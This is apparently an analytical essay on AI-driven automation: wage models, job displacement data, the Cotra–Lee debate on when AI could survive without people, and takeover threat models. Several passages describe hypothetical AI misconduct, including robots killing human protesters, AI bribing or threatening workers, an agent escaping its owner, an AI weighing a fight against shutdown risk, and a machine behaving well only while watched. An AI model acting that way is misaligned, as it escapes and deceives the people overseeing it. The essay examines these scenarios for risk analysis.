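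Two steps in their argument need more support. The first is the step from losing influence to extinction. They think extinction is plausible because people need a lot of land and energy to live, but a society could leave most people powerless for centuries and still feed them. They also quote Critch's far bolder 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement, and few of the steps leading to extinction have a track record from which to calculate a probability.

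The other weak step is the assumption that nothing interrupts the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios rely on uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could itself interrupt that progress, through a financial crisis or a government elected to stop automation. But unless people use the interruption to change the incentives, firms will go back to automating when it ends.

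### Robots as workers, customers and voters

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which robots take over legally. The paper sorts omnicides, events in which all or almost all humans are killed, by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI intended to kill. The story illustrates a separate category for deaths that nobody intended.

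The scenario begins in 2026, when language models handle so much business correspondence that customers get annoyed if a human answers. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. They are patient and good company, and many people come to regard them as friends. By 2028 or 2029, people debate whether owning robots is slavery, and more and more courts and parliaments grant them rights. Meanwhile, politicians promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and some countries eventually let AI systems stand for office.

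In one scenario, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon do most of the work, buy most of the goods and cast most of the votes. Landowners earn more from solar panels for machines than from crops, so food runs short. People protest, but they are a poor minority. Machines kill the few who turn to violence, and most of the others starve.

The dates look too early. Customers in 2026 still want to talk to people, and robots are far too rare for the rest of the timetable. But the story covers something that Critch's earlier one left out. Shareholders and voters could protect people from an automated economy, but neither protection would work if robots could own themselves and vote. Legislators would have to grant each of these rights, so they would have several chances to stop. They could also protect robots from cruelty without letting them vote, as most countries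 do with animals. Even if robots have feelings, giving them votes would be unwise, because whoever built the most robots could win every election.

### How a machine's cost caps wages

All these stories depend on the assumption that people will no longer be able to live on what they earn. If a machine does a job as well as a person for $5 an hour, no employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than $5. Many economists reply that people will still have work because of comparative advantage. According to this principle, everyone gains if each worker does the job for which they give up the least other output, even if someone else is better at every job.

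Suppose a machine and a person can each either check engineering plans or sew shirts.

| | Pages checked in an hour | Shirts sewn in an hour | Pages given up to sew one shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but the person gives up fewer checked pages by sewing a shirt. If an employer hires someone to sew one shirt, a machine has six more minutes to check ten more pages, so there is a job for the person. But if the machine costs $5 an hour, those six minutes are worth only 50 cents, which is the most the employer will pay for an hour of human work. At that rate, a person earns at most $5 for a ten-hour day.

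Low pay would not necessarily mean poverty if prices fell too. Ignoring the cost of cloth, an hour's wage would still buy the one shirt a person could have sewn in that time. Food is different because growing it takes land that machines could also use. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land might average 20 kilowatts, or 480 kilowatt-hours a day. If the landowner could make 2 cents on each kilowatt-hour after paying for the panels, a farmer would have to offer at least $9.60 a day to rent the land. The rent alone would then make a day's food cost nearly twice the person's daily wage.

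The person in this example works full time at their comparative advantage but can't afford to eat. The example doesn't describe the near future. Solar panels work in deserts, where crops don't grow, so machines would probably fill a lot of cheaper land before competing for good farmland.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. The essay uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital such as factories (K) and land (W). With illustrative exponents, it looks like this:

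Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is 0.6 × A × L^−0.4 × K^0.3 × W^0.1. Because L has a negative exponent, more labour lowers the wage, and every AGI counts as labour.

| What changes | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour grows 10 times | 40% |
| Labour and capital both grow 10 times | 79% |
| Labour and capital both grow 1,000 times | 50% |
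| Labour and capital both grow 1,000 times, and technology doubles | 100% |

Wages therefore depend on whether technology improves faster than land becomes scarce. Since the Industrial Revolution, it has. Epoch AI's essay predicts that this will continue for some time after AGI arrives, but not forever, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. The essay puts the chance of wages falling below the cost of survival at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. In an economy with only human workers, starvation would make labour scarce and push wages up again. With AGI, starvation would no longer have this effect, because machines could replace the lost workers as long as somebody paid for the energy to run them.

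In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs as long as something limits computing power without also limiting people, such as the difficulty of making chips. He imagines that a certain amount of computing power could provide either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour, while a human doctor provides only $200 worth of care. It would still make sense to employ the doctor, because using the computer for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 worth of engineering.

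Smith accepts that the argument fails if machines and people compete for the same scarce things. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling carts, but stables took up expensive land in cities and horses took time to look after. He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. His economics on this point is largely the same as in Epoch AI's essay. The main differences are over whether chips or land will run short first, and whether governments will step in.

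### Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed"

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out the long run more formally. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that total computing power ("compute") will grow without limit. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as the arts and hospitality, which can stay the same size without holding the economy back.

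Compute eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Human work is then worth the compute it saves. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work would take ten units of compute, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere, the plumber earns $30 for that hour. Only people may do some supplementary jobs, but pay in those jobs has the same kind of ceiling, because firms would automate them if wages rose above it. Smith expects pay to keep rising as society gets richer, but in Restrepo's model it stops rising because the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level.

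If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the total compute, H is the compute that would replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the world's compute at about 10^21 calculations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 calculations a second. If the world's compute doubled every year, it would reach that total after about 16 years, and labour's share would fall to 1 percent about seven years later. This assumes that AGI already exists and needs as much compute as a brain, so it shows how quickly the share could fall but not when.

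Restrepo shows that even as workers' share of income falls, their total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because they could otherwise form a separate economy and produce what they used to. Some workers could still end up much worse off. Wages change gradually if compute is the main constraint, as firms automate one task after another, but if the constraint is better software, a breakthrough can suddenly make a worker's skills worthless.

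Restrepo acknowledges that the reassuring result also depends on compute and labour being the only scarce resources. An Amish community can live without computers, but it has to pay the same price for farmland as everyone else. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own these resources and would earn more from them. Those higher earnings wouldn't help anyone who owns none of these resources.

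Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the paper's conclusions do little to promote AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the model and call the future it describes possible and radical. The title of Restrepo's paper refers to a loss that income can't repair. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the future Restrepo describes, hardly anyone would notice.

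### What could protect people

People could live on capital instead of wages, as many retired people do. This assumes that most people own some capital before their wages fall, and that the law keeps protecting it. To keep their share of the economy, they would also need capital that grows as fast as the economy does. If somebody's savings grew by 5 percent a year in an economy growing by 20 percent, after 20 years they would have 2.7 times as much money, but their share of the economy would have fallen by 93 percent. They would be richer in most ways but could still be outbid for land. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not starve, however, so the example is better evidence of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

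Voters could also tax the machines' owners. Hopes of shared abundance rely on the idea that in a very rich economy, a small tax would be enough to support everyone. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Both proposals depend on governments still obeying voters when they no longer need voters' work.

A third hope is that people will still want other people to do some things. Nobody would pay to watch robots play tennis just because they hit the ball harder. In a survey reported by ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026), 82 percent of consumers said they preferred human customer support. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer than before the car. No economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Restrepo also doubts that parents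 would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked a human touch. Even where the preference lasts, customers need money to act on it. If only the owners of machines had money, everyone else would compete to entertain and serve them.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests. A delegate would have to be loyal, affordable and about as capable as the AI systems that companies use. It could find someone a better job or spot a harmful clause in a contract, but it couldn't get much for a person with nothing to bargain with. And if each delegate pursued only its own user's advantage, competition would continue as before. Delegates would help most if they could negotiate agreements that limited competition for everybody, which people have often failed to do themselves.

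### How far machines have replaced workers

In late 2026 there is much more evidence that AI can do people's work than that it has taken their jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort. Its previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, had scored about 21 percent.

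That is roughly a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. The projects all involve work that people can do remotely on a computer, so the index doesn't cover plumbing or nursing. The best model still fails on more than half of the projects. A hospital can't accept an AI that fails half the time, but a freelancer's client may if the results are easy to check.

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement because language models can often handle the conversations involved. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from a year earlier. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service,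 sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent reached technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher.

Contact center employment in the Philippines seems to contradict this. According to the Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026), the industry's association counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, and expected 1.73 million in 2026. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is making the overseas industry grow. Cheaper service can attract more customers, and AI can make each worker more useful.

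Both sets of figures can be right. The decline began in rich countries, so companies may have moved some of the remaining work to cheaper ones. The Philippine total also includes accounting, personnel work and other services, which could grow while telephone work shrank. The industry's revenue rose by 6.9 percent in 2025 and its employment by about 4 percent, so revenue per worker rose by about 3 percent. An industry can keep adding workers only while demand grows faster than output per worker. India's position already looks weaker. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* reports that the country's top IT firms added a net 17 employees in nine months.

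Punongbayan, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, points out that the Philippine industry might have hired even more people without AI. He also cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear link between AI use and unemployment in the United States, and an International Labour Organization review that found little large-scale displacement. An August 2026 Stanford study, however, found slower employment growth among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The researchers don't claim that AI caused this. If it did, unemployment figures could leave out much of the change, because firms can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

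## The 2026 dispute over when AI could survive without people

Software that replaces a call centre still needs people to make its chips and keep its power on. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed forecasting when AI would become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep making copies of itself if every human died. She preferred this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because she thought arguments about AGI had become unhelpful, with some people already applying the term to existing models. She thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

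An AI would have to reach this milestone before it could outlive humanity, because until then it would need people to keep it running. An AI that misjudged its own needs could still kill those people, as the robots in *R.U.R.* do. An AI could also trick or force people into building what it lacked, so Cotra doesn't want anyone to wait for this milestone before working on safety.

### What the machines would have to do

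If the machines ran on hardware like today's, they would have at least six jobs to do without help:

- **Power:** run the power stations and the grid, and replace them as they wear out.
- **Repair:** maintain the data centres, their cooling systems and the robots themselves.
- **Mining:** dig up raw materials, including the very pure quartz that goes into chips.
- **Wafers:** turn the quartz into thin discs of silicon.
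- **Chip-making:** etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns with light.
- **Robots:** build the bodies that do all this work.

The robots need chips from plants that themselves need robots, so the whole system has to work at once. This is the problem of closure again, although these machines would start with the factories already on Earth and wouldn't have to fit within NASA's 100-ton limit.

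AI systems could put off some of the work by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips. Cotra's definition requires the population to keep growing, so the machines would also have to find new materials and sources of power, cope with their own pollution and invent technology that people don't have. Machines that kept existing data centres running for a thousand years without adding to them would not meet the definition, even though they would have outlived humanity.

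Companies would also have to hand these jobs to the machines. Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical obstacles to delay this by no more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. That describes AI laboratories well but is less true of power companies and mines, whose equipment lasts for decades.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

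In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra divides automation into stages by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people stopped working. Farm output would fall to zero, although removing the machines instead would also cut the harvest by well over 90 percent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive.

| Threshold | What happens when all the people stop working |
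|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps by nearly all of it, but machines still produce something |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AI systems stopped instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were getting in the way |

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a computer can draw against another computer by playing every move their own computer suggests, but then the person contributes nothing. Cotra earlier defined "full automation" of AI research, which falls between parity and supremacy, as the point when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed.

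Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it already had. She thinks parity would take another couple of years and supremacy less than a year after that, which adds up to about 2031. The arrival of adequacy will be hard to confirm, because a company whose AI could barely do research alone would have no reason to test this by taking its human researchers off the work.

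AI production, which covers chips, power plants and everything else AI runs on, has the same three thresholds. Cotra thinks AI that can do research better than people would also learn physical skills from very little data, so the remaining work would mainly be to install it widely and build enough robots. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said AI might beat the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s and control enough machinery to make more of itself one or two years later.

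This is the boldest step in her forecast. A chess program can play millions of games overnight, but an AI learning to run a chip plant would wait weeks or months to see some of its mistakes, because each wafer takes that long to make. Better simulations and running many experiments at once would help.

Adequacy in AI production would be close to self-sufficiency but not the same, because chips wear out. Suppose factories make half as many AI chips each year as are in use, and chips last six years. The machines would have to replace a sixth of their chips every year, so output could fall by two thirds before their numbers shrank. If output fell by 95 percent, their numbers would fall to about 15 percent of the original and then hold steady, if the remaining machines could still run the factories.

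### Ten years or fifty

In June 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and the chance that it would never happen at 10 to 20 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, or about 2076, which is within the lifetimes of many people alive now.

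Lee argued from experience with simpler robots. Six years earlier he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits slowed their spread. Waymo's driverless cars handled about 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, and the remaining errors took far longer to remove than people expected.

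These are good reasons to add years to any forecast about robots, but weaker reasons for adding 40 years. Waymo eventually solved its problem, and a robot that could replace a skilled worker would earn much more than one that delivers food.

#### Hands

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are so limited. Lee blames their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that control software is the bigger problem, as it was for driverless cars.

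Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, offers evidence for Cotra's side. People began using remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do a job through a crude machine, better software should be able to do it through the same machine. However, people choose remote-control jobs that suit the equipment, and technicians stand by to repair it. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if engineers redesigned other machines, for example by giving them bigger knobs.

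#### Repair and scale

Lee's second doubt is about the durability of robots. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying. If a factory made a million robots a year and each lasted a week with nobody able to repair it, only about 19,000 would be working at any time.

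Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as output grows, but he did not agree that anyone can predict when robots will become reliable. Once a prototype with all the necessary abilities exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to build between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots.

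#### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on this tacit knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that a shortage of trained staff makes it hard to build chip plants in America. Lee wasn't sure automation would solve this, because he assumed that the routine tasks were already mostly automated and that the staff were there to handle unusual faults.

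Cotra's first answer works only if AI learns from the engineers while they are alive and willing to teach it. Her second answer doesn't require their help, but the AI would have to finish its experiments before the existing chips failed.

#### The last 1 percent

Most factories don't need a humanoid robot, because a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of a task and a person can bring it the parts. Lee expects this kind of automation to reach 95 or 99 percent of many jobs and stop there for a long time, because removing the last person would cost more than employing one. The remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. Somebody would have to be at a mine in Chile when its machinery jammed, and somebody else to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

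Collier raised a related problem: there is a strong incentive to automate chip-making, but less to automate the thousands of obscure industries that supply it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become capable of all these jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing together.

They also discussed a halfway stage in which AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thought such a system might need only thousands of people, alongside millions of robots, while Lee thought it would probably need tens of millions of people. His figure roughly fits his view of the last 1 percent, since 1 percent of the world's more than three billion workers is over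 30 million.

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. She would like someone to count them and track the number, because it affects how a takeover could happen. An AI that needed 30 million workers would have to control something like a country, but one that needed a few hundred could bribe or threaten them.

#### Machines that grow

Robots might be the wrong technology for making AI self-sufficient. Lee pointed out that aeroplanes are faster than birds, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. The human hand might have a similar advantage over anything made of steel and plastic. If so, he said, self-sufficient AI might require a new kind of engineering that is decades away.

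Cotra thinks biology could also let AI survive without people sooner. A very capable AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that very small things can replicate using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, but not that anyone can make such things compute or build to order. Nobody has yet built the molecular machines that alarmed Bill Joy. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about how quickly AI far cleverer than people could invent radically new technology.

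### An economy that builds its own workers

Factories can make almost everything they need except people. A building firm with nine drivers gains little from a tenth excavator. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could make workers as well as excavators, and each new factory would help to build the next. The rapid growth that might follow is called an "industrial explosion".

The speed of growth would depend on how long a factory takes to build another and how much of its output the owners reinvest. If each automated factory could build another in two years, and three quarters of the factories did so while the rest made consumer goods, the number of factories would grow by 75 percent every two years and double about every two and a half years.

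Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Cotra's former employer, started with US government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder then replaced the workers with robots and chips and used a method devised by John von Neumann to estimate the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. With 2017 production methods, it could double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they would be a small part of total output. If half the output went to people, the economy would grow by about 50 percent a year and double every 20 months.

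This is much faster than today's growth because people now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without anyone to work in them.

Growth would begin more slowly, because few robots exist and the tools for making them are scarce. In Binder's simulations, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Factories might also employ more people during the boom, so the change could look harmless in early job figures.

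Natural resources would limit growth later. People use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so energy is plentiful, but collecting it takes materials. Solar plants use roughly 5.5 tons of copper per megawatt of capacity. If their average output were a fifth of capacity, supplying ten times the world's present energy use would take about 5 billion tons of copper, most of the 6.6 billion tons in known and suspected deposits. Machines could use poorer ore or switch to aluminium wire, as NASA's team planned to do on the Moon. Binder calculates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

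The tables are good evidence that a fully automated economy could grow much faster than the present one, but they can't show when full automation will arrive. They also cover average purchases but not skills. For example, a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and doubling its budget wouldn't double its output within a year if its suppliers needed longer to learn the work.

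Binder argues that growth could continue for a long time even if machines couldn't do the last few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a reasonable argument about growth, but the machines would still depend on people. By the same arithmetic, an economy in which people did 1 percent of the work could grow a hundredfold and still fail if those people died. An industrial explosion could therefore happen years before AI became self-sufficient.

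Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether growth like this is possible. Forecasts of AI's effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000 percent a year. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that each camp relies on a different period of history. Rich economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that much. But over the past 10,000 years growth has sped up, from perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC. The 150-year record is more reliable, but it is a poor guide to an economy that can manufacture workers, because it doesn't include any.

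### The indicators in late 2026

Cotra and Lee both said they would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots that companies make. Lee called humanoids a "canary in the coal mine", because rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people still had an essential part. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), citing the market research firm Counterpoint, reports that companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter.

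Counts of robots for the first half of 2026 are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 and another firm 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. All three figures are a tiny fraction of the number of human workers.

If production in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000 robots. The table shows when the total made since the start of 2026 would pass one million, about the least that Cotra thinks an AI civilization would need, and 100 million, the low end of Lee's range. The totals don't subtract robots that wear out.

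| Yearly output doubles every | One million robots | 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2028 | 2032 |
| 12 months | 2030 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2032 | 2045 |

The growth in the fastest row is unlikely without a big expansion in parts production. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, called reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present supply of reducers would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged from the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The six-month trend would require nearly 14 million. Their estimates leave out robots helping to build robots, which could raise the later figures.

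What the robots do matters as much as how many there are. Vedomosti reports that most of the recent growth came from service work in shops, amusement parks and public transport. Factories and warehouses mainly use humanoids in trials. Greeting visitors at a theme park is a real commercial use for robots, but it doesn't bring machines closer to running a power station.

Robot prices have fallen far enough to support Cotra's side. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would recover its price in six weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the cost of power and repairs, and no robot on sale can yet replace such a worker in most jobs.

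The limits of robots' hands and durability still support Lee's view. Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California in October 2026, and its head, Elon Musk, hopes to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla could build many robots before it knows how long they will last. The same month, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that deliveries to customers had slipped for reasons including the robot's hands, durability and AI. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* notes that Tesla hasn't published a price or said how many it has made.

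There is little evidence on how much chip plants depend on people. Cotra wants a map of the whole industry, showing which tasks people and robots each do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the most advanced chips, and at power plants. Nobody seems to have published one. Overhead vehicles already carry wafers between machines in modern plants, which fits Lee's guess that the routine work is automated, but it doesn't show how long a plant could run without its engineers. Tesla and SpaceX are building a chip plant in Texas called Terafab, partly to supply the Optimus robots. The plant could eventually use some of those robots itself, which would support Cotra's forecast more than another million robots in shops would.

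Automation has moved fastest in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading work under supervision is different from doing it alone. Outside forecasters have shortened their timelines. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent.

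These figures support Cotra's dates for research better than her dates for production. Ten years looks early to me for machines that could survive without people, mainly because of repairs and chip plants. But Lee's figure of less than 10 percent within 20 years looks too low, since AI that can do most engineering research would presumably work on both problems.

### Agents that pay their own way

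A software agent could become independent in a much narrower sense if it earned enough to rent its own computers. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe four stages, from an agent that depends on a sponsor to one that covers its costs, survives the loss of any one copy and adapts as conditions change. They found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Small errors build up over long jobs, agents that modify themselves can lose existing skills, and few tests compare what an agent earns with what it costs to run. Agents have since improved, as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index show, but running a business is messier than completing a project. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes attempts to test agents in a real café and shop, where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers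 and government paperwork. Even if a profitable agent escaped its owner, it would still depend on people to build and repair the data centre it rented.

### Solar storms

Machines that could do without people from day to day might still need them after a disaster. In 1859 a huge solar storm, the Carrington Event, disrupted telegraph networks. Techno-Science argues that a similar storm could disable a machine civilization's power plants, factories and repair robots all at once, leaving nothing able to restart them. Such storms don't harm people, so a sensible AI would preserve humanity as insurance.

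Techno-Science cites estimates that a storm of this size has a 3 to 10.3 percent chance of occurring in any decade. If that chance stays constant, the probability of at least one is 26 to 66 percent over a century and 78 to more than 99 percent over five centuries. To last, machines would have to prepare for such storms, which Cotra includes among the dangers they would face.

The damage would probably be less complete than the argument requires. Solar storms mainly drive currents through long conductors such as power lines, and these currents can wreck transformers. A battery-powered robot in a shed would probably be unharmed. Estimates of the harm to modern grids range from short local blackouts to the collapse of society. The storm of May 2024, the largest for over 20 years, did little damage to Britain's infrastructure. Machines could store spare transformers and disconnect their grids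 when they detected an approaching storm.

People would also be slow to help an AI that kept them as insurance, because they would have to survive the blackout themselves and then rebuild a chip industry that, on Lee's estimate, might take decades to restart even with its machines intact. Such an AI would need only enough people to do the rebuilding, which is the same weak protection that Samuel Butler's machines offered.

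### Machine industry off the Earth

A second site would protect the machines better, since a solar storm that hits the Earth will usually miss Mars. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that moving into space would also give machines less reason to fight people. Potapov, who works at the SingularityNET Foundation, an AI organisation, imagines that the first factories on another planet would import their precision parts from Earth, like NASA's lunar factory, and gradually start making their own. Mars has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many useful minerals. Potapov thinks the project could take from several decades to a century.

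During that time the machines would need the Earth's factories, so a war would damage their own suppliers. The move would also gradually protect them from being switched off, which would leave them less to gain from a fight. Suppose an AI gains one unit of whatever it values each year, counts each year's gain as worth 1 percent less than the year before, and faces a 1 percent chance each year that people will shut it down for good. Its expected total is about 50 units. With no risk of shutdown the total would be 100, so a fight that removed the risk would be worth up to 50 units to it. If moving cut the risk to 0.1 percent, its expected total would be about 91, and a fight would be worth at most 9.

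The calculation assumes the AI has already moved. An AI on Earth would first face the higher risk for decades, and people who saw it escaping their control might shut it down sooner. Moving would also take time, so if an automated economy on Earth could double every year or two, an AI that wanted to grow quickly would have a strong reason to stay.

In the early years after the machines left Earth, people would have a chance to study and correct them while both sides gained from trade. Once the factories on Mars could make their own chips, people could no longer pressure the machines by withholding supplies. Potapov doesn't claim that leaving would make the machines benevolent.

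## The bill to ban superintelligence and the case that people will act in time

People can stop machines that still need human supplies, but only if they decide to in time. The prevention view is that they will. The strongest case for this view starts with self-interest, since almost nobody gains from humanity's replacement and the most powerful people have the most to lose. Ajeya Cotra guesses that AI still relies on tens of millions of workers, so machines would also need people for years before they could sustain themselves. Weaker systems will probably misbehave before stronger ones, so people should get warnings while their mistakes are still survivable.

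For prevention to work, four things have to happen:

- People notice the danger while they can still stop the machines.
- Enough companies and countries agree on what to stop.
- Governments still have the means to stop it, which includes knowing where the machines are.
- They act before people depend on the machines so heavily that stopping costs more than anyone will pay.

It is hard to notice the danger early enough to act before people depend on the machines. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is part of ordinary life, and changing it is slow and expensive. The most convincing evidence that machines could replace people would be that machines already did most of the work, and by then people would depend on them.

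### Turing and the power switch

Alan Turing discussed the danger and the obvious remedy in two talks in 1951. In a lecture in Manchester, he said that once machines started to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He also predicted great opposition from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

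In a BBC radio talk that May, Turing said that even if people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity should feel greatly humbled. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Turing didn't explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment to switch off a machine. Switching off a large AI service today could interrupt businesses all over the world, whereas in 1951 a few mathematicians lost an afternoon's work when a computer was switched off. The service's operators would therefore want good evidence first, but they wouldn't have any if the machine behaved well whenever people were watching.

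### Three earlier attempts at restraint

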